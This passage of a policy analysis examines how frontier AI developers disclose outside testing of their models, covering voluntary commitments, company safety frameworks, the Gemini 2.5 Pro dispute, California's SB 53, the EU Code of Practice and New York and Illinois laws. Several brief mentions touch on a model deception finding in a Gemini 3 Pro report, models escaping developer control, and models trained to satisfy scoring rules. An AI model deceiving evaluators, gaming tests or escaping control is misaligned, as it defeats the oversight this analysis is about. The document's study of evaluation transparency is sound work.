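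Lizzeri also found that competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure. Dranove and Jin are less optimistic, because more certifiers also give sellers more opportunity to shop around. In AI, the developer usually chooses the tester and controls access to the unreleased model, so an evaluator that insisted on publishing everything could lose the work to one that didn't.

### Reputation and liability

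One objection is that even a vague claim is informative, because large developers have too much to lose by misleading people and would be unlikely to invent an outside test. They release new models every few months, want governments and businesses to trust them, and in many places face legal penalties for false statements to customers or investors.

Major developers probably don't invent tests, so when one says that outsiders tested its model, readers can be fairly confident that some outsiders did. But in every row of the table above, the test took place and the developer's statement was literally true. Even with a true statement, the reader ended at 17%, because the test might have been weak and bad news might not have come out.

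Liability is most useful when a statement is specific enough for someone to prove it wrong. Grossman suggested that sellers could offer a warranty when quality is too hard to describe or verify. For example, a lawyer could promise to charge $10,000 for a win and only $1,000 for a loss, which works because everyone can see who won the case. A warranty against a model helping someone build a weapon would be much harder to write, since the failure might be secret or impossible to trace to the model.

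Reputation could do more by making the developer more willing to report adverse findings. In the example, if the developer reported every adverse finding, the reader's estimate would fall from 17% to 13%. It could not fall to 5%, because the reader still wouldn't know whether the test was strong or weak.

Anonymity also weakens the reputational pressure on a tester to do its job well. A named evaluator may lose the public's trust if it misses an obvious danger, but an unnamed one has a reputation only among the developers that might hire it, and they may prefer a lenient tester. Dranove and Jin describe this pattern in American car emissions inspections, where garages known for passing cars easily can attract more business.

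A reader who trusts a company because of its past conduct can reasonably start below 20%. If they start at 5%, the vague claim lowers that to about 4%, so nearly all of their confidence comes from what they already believed about the company.

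## What have companies promised to disclose about outside testing?

The leading AI companies have promised to let outsiders test their models and to publish safety reports. They did not promise to name the testers or describe the testers' access to the models in any of the three main voluntary agreements, which were brokered by the White House, the hosts of the 2024 Seoul summit and the G7. Their own safety frameworks mostly leave outside testing to the company's discretion. A company that publishes a claim about outside testing without naming the tester is therefore rarely breaking a clear promise.

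### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven US companies, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, agreed to the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In the first, they promised internal and external red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses, on subjects including weapons, hacking, self-copying and bias. They also promised to use "independent domain experts" whenever they publicly release a major new model that the commitments cover. In the sixth, they agreed to publish a report on each significant new model, covering the safety evaluations they conducted and the results of adversarial testing.

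The companies promised outside testing and some account of the results. They did not promise to separate the outsiders' results from their own, and they are allowed to leave out evaluations of dangerous capabilities that would be irresponsible to publish. They also agreed to disclose their "red-teaming and safety procedures". A strict reader might take "procedures" to include the testers' access, but the text doesn't mention access or the testers' names. An Associated Press story published by PBS, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), reported that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology.

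It is also unclear which models the commitments cover. The July text applies to models more powerful than the "current industry frontier", and gives GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples. If "current" means July 2023, the commitments cover almost every flagship model since. If the frontier advances as better models are released, a company whose new model is only the second best does not have to produce a report.

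A second version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), followed in September. It covers models more powerful than the company's own best, so a new flagship is covered even if a competitor's model is better. But it adds a reference to "contractual obligations" to the passage on red-teaming. A company that had signed a confidentiality agreement with a tester might cite that phrase, although the wording is too vague to show whether its drafters intended this.

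### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies, among them Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu (now Z.ai), signed the next set of promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial copy of the text, they affirmed external red-teaming for severe and novel threats as a current best practice. Three of the eight numbered commitments also bear on outside testing:

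- Commitment I: companies should consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate", for example from independent evaluators or their home governments.
- Commitment VII: companies will be publicly transparent about how they carry out commitments I to VI, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They should still share the details with trusted actors, including their home governments.
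- Commitment VIII: companies will explain "how, if at all, external actors" take part in assessing the risks of their models, the adequacy of their safety frameworks and their compliance with them.

The last of these comes closer than anything else in the three agreements to a rule about outside-testing claims. Because of the words "if at all", a company can comply by stating that no outsiders took part, but it can't comply by saying nothing.

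### Does an unnamed claim satisfy the Seoul text?

A company can meet Commitment VIII without naming its outside testers if it explains what they did. The commitment lists types of external actor (governments, civil society, academics and the public) but does not call for the names of organisations. A company could write, for example, that "university researchers designed their own hacking tests and reported the results to our safety board". Writing only that "external experts tested the model" would not be enough, because it does not explain how they were involved. Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro probably meets this standard because it describes the tests for each risk, although it does not name the testers. It is less clear whether xAI's card for Grok 4.20 does, because it describes what the tests covered but not the results or what xAI did with them.

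A company could defend disclosing even less. The commitment doesn't explicitly require a separate explanation for each model, so one general paragraph in a safety framework might be enough. It also doesn't specify that the explanation must be public. The commitment appears under a heading about being "appropriately transparent to external actors, including governments", so a company might argue that a private briefing to its government qualifies.

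However, the exception for risk and commercial secrets is part of commitment VII and covers only commitments I to VI, so a company can't use it to justify refusing to explain outsiders' involvement at all. If the purpose was to let outsiders judge how companies assess risk, an explanation that nobody can check does little to achieve it. The stronger reading is that a company complies with the text if it describes the testing without giving names, but not if it says only that testing took place.

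### The Hiroshima reporting framework

In October 2023 the G7 countries agreed a code of conduct for AI developers, known as the Hiroshima code, which calls for a mix of internal and independent external testing. In February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) launched a questionnaire on how companies follow the code. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025) lists 13 developers that pledged to take part, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI but not Meta or xAI. The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

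One question in the framework is whether the company uses independent outside expertise to identify and evaluate risks and, if so, how. As in Seoul, companies can choose whether to disclose the testers' names and access. Meltzer, Mir Teijeiro and colleagues (2026), who assessed the first round, describe the framework as broadly flexible and the reporting as valuable to companies internally and externally. That flexibility also makes the answers hard to compare, because each company decides how much detail to give about its use of outside expertise.

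In its answer of 22 April 2025, Google (2025) wrote that outside groups, including "a government body", had designed their own tests of Gemini 1.5. Some worked full-time and others one or two days a week. Some attacked the model by hand and reported their impressions, while others built automated tests and produced figures. The testers reported periodically to Google's internal team and governance groups. Google did not name any of the outside groups.

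This is more informative than many system cards, and it shows that a company can adequately explain how testing was done without naming the testers. But the questionnaire covers the company rather than a particular model. Google used Gemini 1.5 as its example, although Gemini 2.5 Pro was already publicly available. A buyer of the newer model would have learned nothing about who had tested it.

| | White House (2023) | Seoul (2024) | Hiroshima questionnaire (2025) |
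|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Yes, for major releases within scope | Yes, as a current best practice | Asks whether it happens; the G7 code calls for it |
| Statement on whether outsiders took part | Only implied, through reports on red-teaming | Yes, even if none did | Yes |
| Testers' names | No | No | No |
| What the testers did | Evaluations and results, but not separately for outsiders | An explanation of "how" outsiders are involved | An explanation of "how" the company uses outside expertise |
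| Testers' access | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

### Twenty-one governance frameworks

Vagueness about access is common well beyond these three agreements. Staufer and colleagues scored evaluation reports and also examined 21 governance frameworks: six sets of national or EU rules, nine other documents such as summit declarations and technical guidance, and six company policies. For each item, they gave a framework 1 if it required or recommended reporting that item and 0 otherwise.

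Of the 21, only the EU's AI Act (read together with a draft of its code of practice) and the International AI Safety Report covered reporting of the evaluators' access and resources. Eight covered the integrity of the process, such as how the developer chose and paid the evaluators. The Seoul summit text covered only what the evaluators tested.

None of the six company policies scored on access. Anthropic's, Google DeepMind's and Meta's scored on integrity, while Microsoft's, OpenAI's and xAI's did not. These were early versions, with OpenAI's dating from 2023 and xAI's still a draft. A score of 1 is also easy to get, because the method scores a brief recommendation the same as a detailed rule.

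A larger share of the evaluation reports than of these frameworks covered access, and a smaller share covered integrity. Few frameworks called for details about access. More called for details about integrity, but many reports omitted them.

### What the companies' own frameworks promise

At Seoul the signatories also agreed to publish a safety framework, a policy that states which risks they test for and what they do at given thresholds. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, rated the 12 frameworks that companies had published. Six signatories, including Mistral and Zhipu, had not published one. DeepSeek and Alibaba had not signed the Seoul commitments.

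The researchers scored each framework on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and a phrase like "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". Anthropic scored highest overall at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and the median was 18%.

The companies scored poorly on outside evaluation. None scored above 25% for letting third parties vet or shape its testing methods. Anthropic scored highest for letting third parties repeat its tests, at 50%, and OpenAI scored 25%, though both kept the right to decide whether to allow it. All 12 companies scored zero for promising to let outside evaluators report their findings independently and without suppression.

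Companies did better on outside audits, which check whether a company follows its framework or whether its controls work. The table compares the five largest developers on this criterion and on what they promised about outside involvement.

| Developer | What the framework promises about outsiders | Score for outside audit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (May 2025 version) | Outside input on assessments; a compliance review about once a year | 75% |
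| OpenAI | Outside tests of safeguards if it judges them necessary and good tests are available; outside checks of security | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | Outside expertise, at its discretion | 10% |
| Meta | Outside experts "where relevant" | 10% |
| xAI | Possible outside review, with stated levels of access for reviewers | 10% |

Anthropic's score needs some qualification because its yearly review covered "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had run a promised test without judging whether the test was any good. The score also predates the new version of its policy that Anthropic issued in February 2026. None of the commitments on outside evaluation that Stelling and colleagues credit to these five companies is a promise to name a tester.

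G42, an Abu Dhabi company that promised annual external audits, received the highest score for outside audit, 90%. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework. The researchers disclosed this, which gives readers a reason to check whether the rating was generous, and published their reasoning for every score so that readers can do so.

The ratings cover written promises, and companies can do less or more than they promise. xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card and published one only later. Anthropic's rated framework did not promise non-interference, but the company later gave up any veto over METR's analysis of its risks.

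### "Where required or appropriate"

Google has updated its policy since that rating. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April, commits the company to involving external parties "where required or appropriate" to inform its approach. Google will bring in external experts "as needed" when a model approaches a dangerous threshold and will review external evaluations "as appropriate". It also "may engage" governments. "Required" presumably refers to legal duties. Beyond those, Google decides what is appropriate, so if it released a model without outside tests, no reader could show that it had broken the commitment.

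Google's commitment to disclose is just as narrow. Google aims to share information with government authorities if a model has reached a critical capability level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. That information may include the design and results of its evaluations. For a model that Google considers safe to release, the framework contains no promise to publish test results, the testers' names or the access they had.

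The framework also allows Google to rely on older tests. Google conducts a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model, and must repeat it for a later version only if the model's abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier conclusion that the risk was acceptable. Outside findings on one version can therefore be applied to several later ones, though skipping a full reassessment may be reasonable after a minor update.

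Google has done more than this framework commits it to, since it published a long safety report on Gemini 3 Pro that included the deception finding. But the extra disclosure is at Google's discretion, so the company could publish less about a later model without breaking its word.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-known accusation that a company broke these promises is against Google. On 25 March 2025, it released a public preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. Two weeks later, Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that this appeared to violate the White House, Hiroshima and Seoul commitments. Google told them that a report was "forthcoming" but did not say whether the UK or US government institutes had evaluated the model.

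The six-page card that followed on 16 April did not mention outside testing. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, called it "meager" and suggested that Google either had not finished its safety tests or was holding back the results until a full launch. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, reported that Google called any suggestion that it had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate" and said a more detailed technical report would follow when it made the final version fully available. On 28 April Google added its reference to unnamed outside testers.

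In August UK lawmakers signed an open letter, organised by PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. PauseAI made two main charges in a supporting document. It said Google had gone against the spirit of commitment I, because its first safety report appeared nearly a month into the public preview and did not mention outside tests. It also said Google had broken commitment VIII outright by not saying whether governments took part in testing, even when journalists asked. Google then told Time magazine that it had shared the model with UK AISI only after the March release.

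The charge about timing is the weaker one under the agreements' exact wording. None of the three agreements sets a deadline for a safety report, and Google could argue that a preview was not yet the full release. But that argument would let a company postpone its report for as long as it called a product a preview, and Google was already making this preview widely available to American college students.

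Google also broke no explicit rule by giving UK AISI the model late. Under commitment I, companies must assess risks before deployment but need only consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". Critics inferred from the late access that no outsider had tested the model before its release. That inference is plausible and consistent with the "Preview 05-06" label on the version outsiders tested, but other testers could have had access earlier.

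The charge under commitment VIII is stronger. The commitment lists governments as its first example of an external actor, and for months Google would not say whether any had taken part. Google's best defence is that the commitment doesn't require an answer for each model, and that its Hiroshima report that April had described a government body's work on Gemini 1.5. If that defence succeeds, the commitment guarantees little, because a company could satisfy it with a statement about an older model and an unnamed government.

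Google maintained that it had complied with the Seoul text, and its critics disagreed. Nobody had the authority to settle the dispute, because the text does not provide for a referee or a penalty. Publicity did have some effect, since the reference to outside testers and the information about UK AISI both came after public criticism.

### Testing agreements with the US government

The US government also tests models under voluntary agreements. In August 2024 its AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. These agreements name the tester, unlike the three sets of public commitments, but they don't guarantee that the public will see its findings.

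In late 2024 the US institute and its UK counterpart published two early joint reports, one on an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one on OpenAI's o1. Staufer and colleagues gave both reports full marks for describing what the institutes tested and the limits of the work, 1 out of 2 for access, and zero for integrity. The zero means that even two government bodies writing under their own names did not explain the terms on which they worked with the companies.

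The public record is thinner for some later models. It includes OpenAI's own summary of testers' findings on GPT-5 and Google's statement that the US government was getting early access to Gemini 4 Argon.

Private government testing fits the Seoul commitments, since companies agreed to give trusted actors the details they withhold from the public. A government that receives a full report can act on it, for instance by asking the company to delay a release or fix a safeguard, but readers outside government can't tell whether it did. If neither side publishes the findings, a reader told that a US institute tested a model knows who the tester was but not the result, and has to ask the institute, which may not be free to answer.

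## What does the law require them to disclose?

The two main sets of rules in force in late 2026 do not clearly require a developer to tell the public who tested its model. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a summary of the extent to which outside evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risk. The EU's Code of Practice calls for much more detail, including the access evaluators had, but most of it goes to the regulator. Laws modelled on California's take effect in New York and Illinois on 1 January 2027, and Illinois will also require yearly independent audits from 2028.

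### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, approved on 29 September 2025, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, only a handful of models exceed that threshold, but analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million count as "large" and have extra duties.

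A large developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A system card can serve as the report. Smaller frontier developers publish a simpler report that does not have to mention evaluators.

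The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. A model must also have helped to make a weapon, committed a serious crime or cyberattack without human oversight, or escaped its developer's control. A developer's report could therefore omit outside tests for bias or bad medical advice.

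Large developers must also publish a safety framework that describes their approach to using third parties, but the law doesn't clearly require them to use any. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the duty as disclosing the involvement of third-party evaluators "if any".

### Would "independent groups tested the model" be enough?

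A large developer's system card probably falls short of the law if its only statement about outside testers is "independent groups tested the model." The word "extent" in the law means how much, and that statement shows only that some testing took place. Outsiders could have carried out one assessment or all of them, and they may not have tested for catastrophic risk at all.

The developer would still have a reasonable defence. SB 53 requires only a summary, and it defines neither "extent" nor "third-party evaluator". It encourages but does not require developers to match industry best practice in their disclosures. The legislature also removed more detailed wording before passing the bill, so a court might hesitate to interpret the law as requiring that detail.

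A slightly longer sentence would probably comply: "Two independent groups tested the model for biological and hacking risks, and we ran all other assessments ourselves." This describes the extent of the outsiders' involvement without giving their names, methods, access or payment. xAI's card for Grok 4.20 may well also satisfy this part of the law, because it lists the areas that outsiders examined.

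Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro is a harder case because it does not mention outside testing. If the law treats the model as new or substantially modified, Google had to publish a summary of outsiders' involvement. Google might argue that the earlier report the card refers to contains one, or that no outsiders took part, so there was nothing to summarise. SB 53 does not specify whether a developer that used no outside evaluators must say so. The voluntary Seoul commitments are clearer on this point.

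SB 53 does not assign any agency to decide how much detail is enough. The Office of Emergency Services can make certain rules about incident reporting, and the Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions of who and what the law covers. A dispute over the word "extent" would most likely have to go to court.

### Redactions, false statements and penalties

A developer may redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years.

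These rules give readers little help when the tester is unnamed. The law never requires developers to name the tester, so a developer that leaves the name out has not redacted anything and does not have to explain the omission. The same applies to details of the tester's access and payment.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. Inventing an outside test would almost certainly break this rule. A vague but literally true claim is harder to challenge. It could be misleading if the testing was trivial, but the law exempts statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. The state would also have to find out who the testers were and what they did before it could bring a case.

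*California SB 53* (2025), AGORA's unofficial copy of the full act, allows only the state's Attorney General to sue and sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. The penalties apply only to large developers, although the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also covers smaller frontier developers.

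A large developer can also face a penalty for breaking its own safety framework. If it promises there that a named institute will test every new model, the Attorney General can enforce that promise. A promise to use outsiders "where appropriate" is almost impossible to break, so the law gives cautious companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

### What the July 2025 version would have required

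An earlier version of SB 53 would have settled the question about "independent groups". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis dated 16 July, covers the bill as it stood on 8 July and amendments that its author had agreed to make. Under the 8 July text, a large developer would have had to publish the results of risk assessments by third parties it had contracted. It would also have had to disclose:

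- how much access each third party had before release, and for how long
- whether the third party was independent
- any constraints the developer placed on the assessment, or on what the third party could tell the public or government officials

Merely stating that independent groups had tested the model would plainly have failed this standard, but the text did not explicitly require disclosing the testers' names or how much they were paid.

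The July bill would also have barred developers from using contracts to stop organisations that help assess catastrophic risk from alerting the Attorney General or a federal authority when they had reasonable cause for concern. The whistleblower rules enacted in SB 53 protect only certain employees of the developer, so they do not protect an outside tester who has signed a strict confidentiality agreement.

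The agreed amendments added yearly independent audits from 2030. The auditor would have checked whether the developer had substantially followed its safety protocol, and would have listed any passages too unclear to check. That list could have exposed phrases such as "where appropriate". But the public would have learned little about any one company. The developer would have kept the full report, and the auditor would have sent a high-level summary to the Attorney General, who could have published only anonymised, combined information.

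Lawmakers dropped the audits before passing the bill. In its analysis of 11 September, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed this among several changes made to address opponents' concerns. Other changes simplified the disclosure duties and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The committee called the resulting bill "very light-touch" and noted that it set no particular standards for the disclosures. A company could cite that description to defend a vague summary.

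### When the EU Code requires outside evaluators

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk. Companies can meet those duties by following the Code of Practice, which is voluntary. Those that do not sign it have to show compliance by other means, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

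The Code's safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires signatories to run their own tests and, with two exceptions, to have qualified independent evaluators test each model for systemic risk.

The first exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the company has already assessed or, in some cases, one on the market before the Code appeared. The new model must raise no materially different risk scenarios and score no higher than the older one on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. This exception could cover a small update but should not cover a flagship model that clearly outperforms its predecessor.

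The second exception applies when a company searches early and still can't appoint a qualified evaluator. The Code's example of an adequate search is a public call open for 20 business days. A company that uses this exception must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

### Access, time and independence under the Code

The company must give evaluators adequate access to the model. Where appropriate, this includes its written reasoning, its internal signals and the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model. The company should also give them relevant information, such as earlier test results, and enough computing power and engineering support. It may not store or analyse their prompts and the model's answers without permission.

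The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests, though it gives this as an example, not a fixed minimum. UK AISI and Apollo Research had less time with Claude Sonnet 4.5, as did SecureBio with GPT-6.2 Astra.

An "independent external" evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and must reach its conclusions free from the company's control. The definition does not explicitly rule out payment. A large organisation that charges one developer a modest fee might qualify, while a small firm that gets most of its income from that developer probably would not.

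### What the EU regulator sees and the public does not

Signatories must send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models. They can't redact it unless a national security law requires them to. The report is normally due by the time the model goes on the market, but a company acting in good faith can send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later.

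The report must give the relevant test results, explain how the tests worked and how the company scored them, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test. It must also describe the access and resources that outside evaluators received, unless the evaluators give the AI Office that information themselves. The company must explain why it chose its outside evaluators, which would be hard to do without identifying them. If it used no outside evaluators, it must justify the exception.

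The company must also include any available reports by the evaluators, but only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. A restrictive contract could therefore keep an evaluator's report from the AI Office, though the company would still have to supply the relevant results.

The public is entitled to much less than the AI Office. A signatory must publish a summary of its Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can remove sensitive commercial information. The summary must give a high-level description of the results and safeguards, but the Code does not require it to mention outside evaluators. A developer could therefore tell the AI Office who tested a model and for how long without disclosing either to the public.

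The public may learn more after release. Signatories must then give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. If the evaluators follow the company's disclosure procedure and meet the Code's other conditions, the company normally can't delay or block publication for more than 30 business days. This right to publish is stronger than what OpenAI's testers had for pre-release results on GPT-5, but it doesn't cover tests done before launch.

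The rules for these models took effect on 2 August 2025. The Commission's enforcement powers, including requesting information, obtaining access to models and ordering recalls, were due to start a year later. Companies have to read the Code together with any guidance from the AI Office, so the Office could still set a clearer standard for the public summary.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments aligned the act with California's law. If the amendments also follow California's wording on evaluators, New Yorkers will get the same short summary of outside evaluators' involvement.

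An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act required independent audits, but the final one does not, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). New York does have one advantage over California, because its Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under the act and may be able to specify what developers must disclose about their testers.

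### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois enacted SB 315, a frontier AI safety law, in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that Illinois was the third state to pass such a law and the first to require yearly independent audits. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law's definitions, thresholds and structure closely track those of the California and New York laws.

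The audits begin on 1 January 2028 for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Only the Illinois Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

These audits check compliance, so an auditor won't necessarily test a model. They could still help readers judge claims of outside testing, because a developer's framework must address third-party evaluations and an auditor could check whether the promised ones took place. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists rules on access, reporting, record-keeping and publication of the results. Readers will learn more if the published results identify the auditor and describe any failures in detail.

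### Federal measures

A federal executive order has set up a voluntary scheme for frontier models, according to Crowell & Moring. Because the scheme is voluntary, it does not replace the duties under state law. Federal law could replace the duties in SB 53, which does not apply where federal law overrides it.

SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A confidential testing agreement with the US government might create such a conflict, but probably not often, because a developer can describe the extent of outside testing without naming the tester.

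### The disclosure rules compared

The entries for New York and Illinois marked "probably" assume that those states followed California's wording on evaluators.

| Law or code | Who receives the information | Tester's identity | Scope of testing | Method | Access | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Public | No | Extent of outside involvement in assessing catastrophic risk | No | No | No |
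| EU Code: Model Report | AI Office | In effect, through the explanation of the choice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not explicitly, but evaluators must be financially independent |
| EU Code: published summary | Public, where necessary | No | High-level results only | No | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Public | Probably not | Probably as in California | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
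| Illinois SB 315: transparency report, from January 2027 | Public | Probably not | Probably as in California | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
| Illinois SB 315: yearly audit, from January 2028 | Subject to the act's reporting and publication rules | Unclear for the auditor | Compliance | Unclear | The act regulates the auditor's access; disclosure unclear | Unclear |

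## Why do developers withhold names and methods, and do the reasons hold?

Developers have good reasons to withhold some details of outside tests, such as the questions in a biological weapons test or how a safeguard works. Few of those reasons apply to the tester's name, the dates or the level of access. The main exceptions are secret government work and very small testers, where the name could reveal something sensitive.

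### Stated reasons and inferred ones

The reasons developers give mostly concern confidential information. OpenAI has its testers sign non-disclosure agreements so it can show them non-public material. In its policy, as quoted by Stelling and colleagues, Anthropic promises to publish key information about evaluations, "not including sensitive details". Neither statement is about testers' names, and both companies name several testers.

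Google DeepMind has often left its testers unnamed, but its replies to critics don't explain why. When UK lawmakers complained in August 2025, a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that UK AISI "and other third-party testers" had checked Gemini 2.5. The company also gave TIME three names that its model card had left out: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. Its Gemini 3 Pro safety report, published in November, didn't name any of them as testers. Weeks later, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) listed the same three among the partners that test Google's models, "including Gemini 3". A need for secrecy therefore can't easily explain why the safety report omitted them, although Google may have other testers who need it.

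Outsiders have suggested less flattering motives. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, note that a developer may want to obscure which version evaluators tested, because it could then submit one version for evaluation and sell another. Charnock and colleagues add that developers may fear embarrassing or legally costly findings. They cite a US court's order that the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. These arguments describe incentives and don't show that any AI developer acted on them.

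Each reason applies to some details of a test and not to others.

| Reason for secrecy | Who gives it | What it can justify withholding | What the developer can usually still publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous details | Developers and researchers | Questions, answers, working attacks, details of safeguards | Tester, dates, access, subject of the test |
| Classified work | Inferred | Methods, results, occasionally the tester | That a government body tested the model |
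| Leaks that spoil future tests | Evaluators and Google | Questions, sometimes scoring rules | Tester, dates, access, number of questions, score |
| Non-disclosure agreements | OpenAI | Whatever the contract covers | Anything the developer agrees to release |
| Trade secrets | Developers | Weights, design, training methods and data | Tester, dates, access, a neutral version number |
| Testers' personal safety | Inferred | Staff names | The organisation |
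| Fear of seeming to endorse the model | Inferred | Occasionally the tester | What the tester did and did not assess |
| Embarrassment or legal exposure | Inferred | Legally privileged material | Unfavourable findings |

### What the Frontier Model Forum recommends

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, set out its approach in *Third-Party Assessments* (August 2025). The paper describes practices that member companies use or have considered, but does not set binding standards.

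The Forum recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and protecting training data and model weights. It says assessors should sign confidentiality agreements and show they can handle sensitive material before they receive it. It warns that detailed documents about safeguards could help someone defeat them.

Under the Forum's approach, the developer chooses the assessor and decides when the work starts and how deep it goes. The Forum argues that developers need to choose carefully because few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely, and their methods vary in quality. That may be true, but the approach also lets a company choose who examines its own product.

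The Forum says little about publication. It asks for "comprehensive results reporting" but doesn't specify whether the results should go to the public or only to the developer, and it leaves rules for sharing findings to future work. Its principles for a good assessment don't include keeping assessors' names secret, and the paper names METR and Apollo Research as examples.

### Dangerous tests and secret ones

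A biological test may contain questions whose answers would help someone make a weapon, and a hacking test may include a working attack. Publishing either could do harm, but publishing the testing organisation's name normally would not. SecureBio and UK AISI put their names to reports on these subjects, and OpenAI named Irregular, one of its hacking testers, after a testing mishap. Disclosing the testers' level of access is also fairly safe, since knowing that the filters were off doesn't show a reader how to turn them off.

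A tester's name can be more sensitive while a test is running. The tester may hold login credentials for a model without safeguards, and Charnock and colleagues warn that an intruder with such access might be able to remove safety controls or steal the weights. A developer could reasonably withhold a small tester's name until the work ends. This reason no longer applies once the developer has cancelled the credentials.

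Classified work is the hardest case because a tester's name can itself reveal sensitive information. The Forum considers outside help especially useful in this area, since developers may lack the data or expertise. If a developer named a laboratory known for a single kind of nuclear material, readers could infer from the name alone which ability the government was worried about. Naming an intelligence agency could reveal its interest in the model, and naming a firm that specialises in attacking one brand of industrial equipment could point to an unrepaired weakness.

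Even then, the developer could usually disclose that a government body had tested for weapons risks, and could name its other testers. The argument doesn't apply to an institute whose role is already public. Google had worked with UK AISI since November 2023, according to Isaac and Larter, so their relationship was not secret when Google declined to say whether the institute had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro.

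### Tests that a leak would spoil

Evaluators also keep test questions secret, often from the developer itself. If a model saw the questions during training, a high score may reflect memory instead of ability. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of such leakage in about half of the 31 models it examined.

An evaluator who tests a model over an ordinary remote connection has to send the questions to the developer's computers in readable form, so some evaluators hold back their best ones. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this is why OpenAI's o3 was tested only on the "semi-private" questions of a reasoning test called ARC-AGI, and not on the fully secret set. Scoring rules may also need protection, because a developer that knows them can train a model to satisfy them without improving what they were meant to measure.

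This is a good reason to keep the questions secret while the test is in use, but it doesn't justify withholding the number of questions, the score or the name of the organisation that wrote them.

### Contracts and trade secrets

A non-disclosure agreement can explain a tester's silence, but it is a poor explanation for a developer's silence, because the developer usually wrote the agreement and can waive its own rights under it. OpenAI's sample terms make the agreement itself confidential, so a tester might hesitate even to confirm that OpenAI had hired it, yet OpenAI names testers in its system cards. An agreement better explains a developer's silence when the tester asked for secrecy, for example to protect a method it sells.

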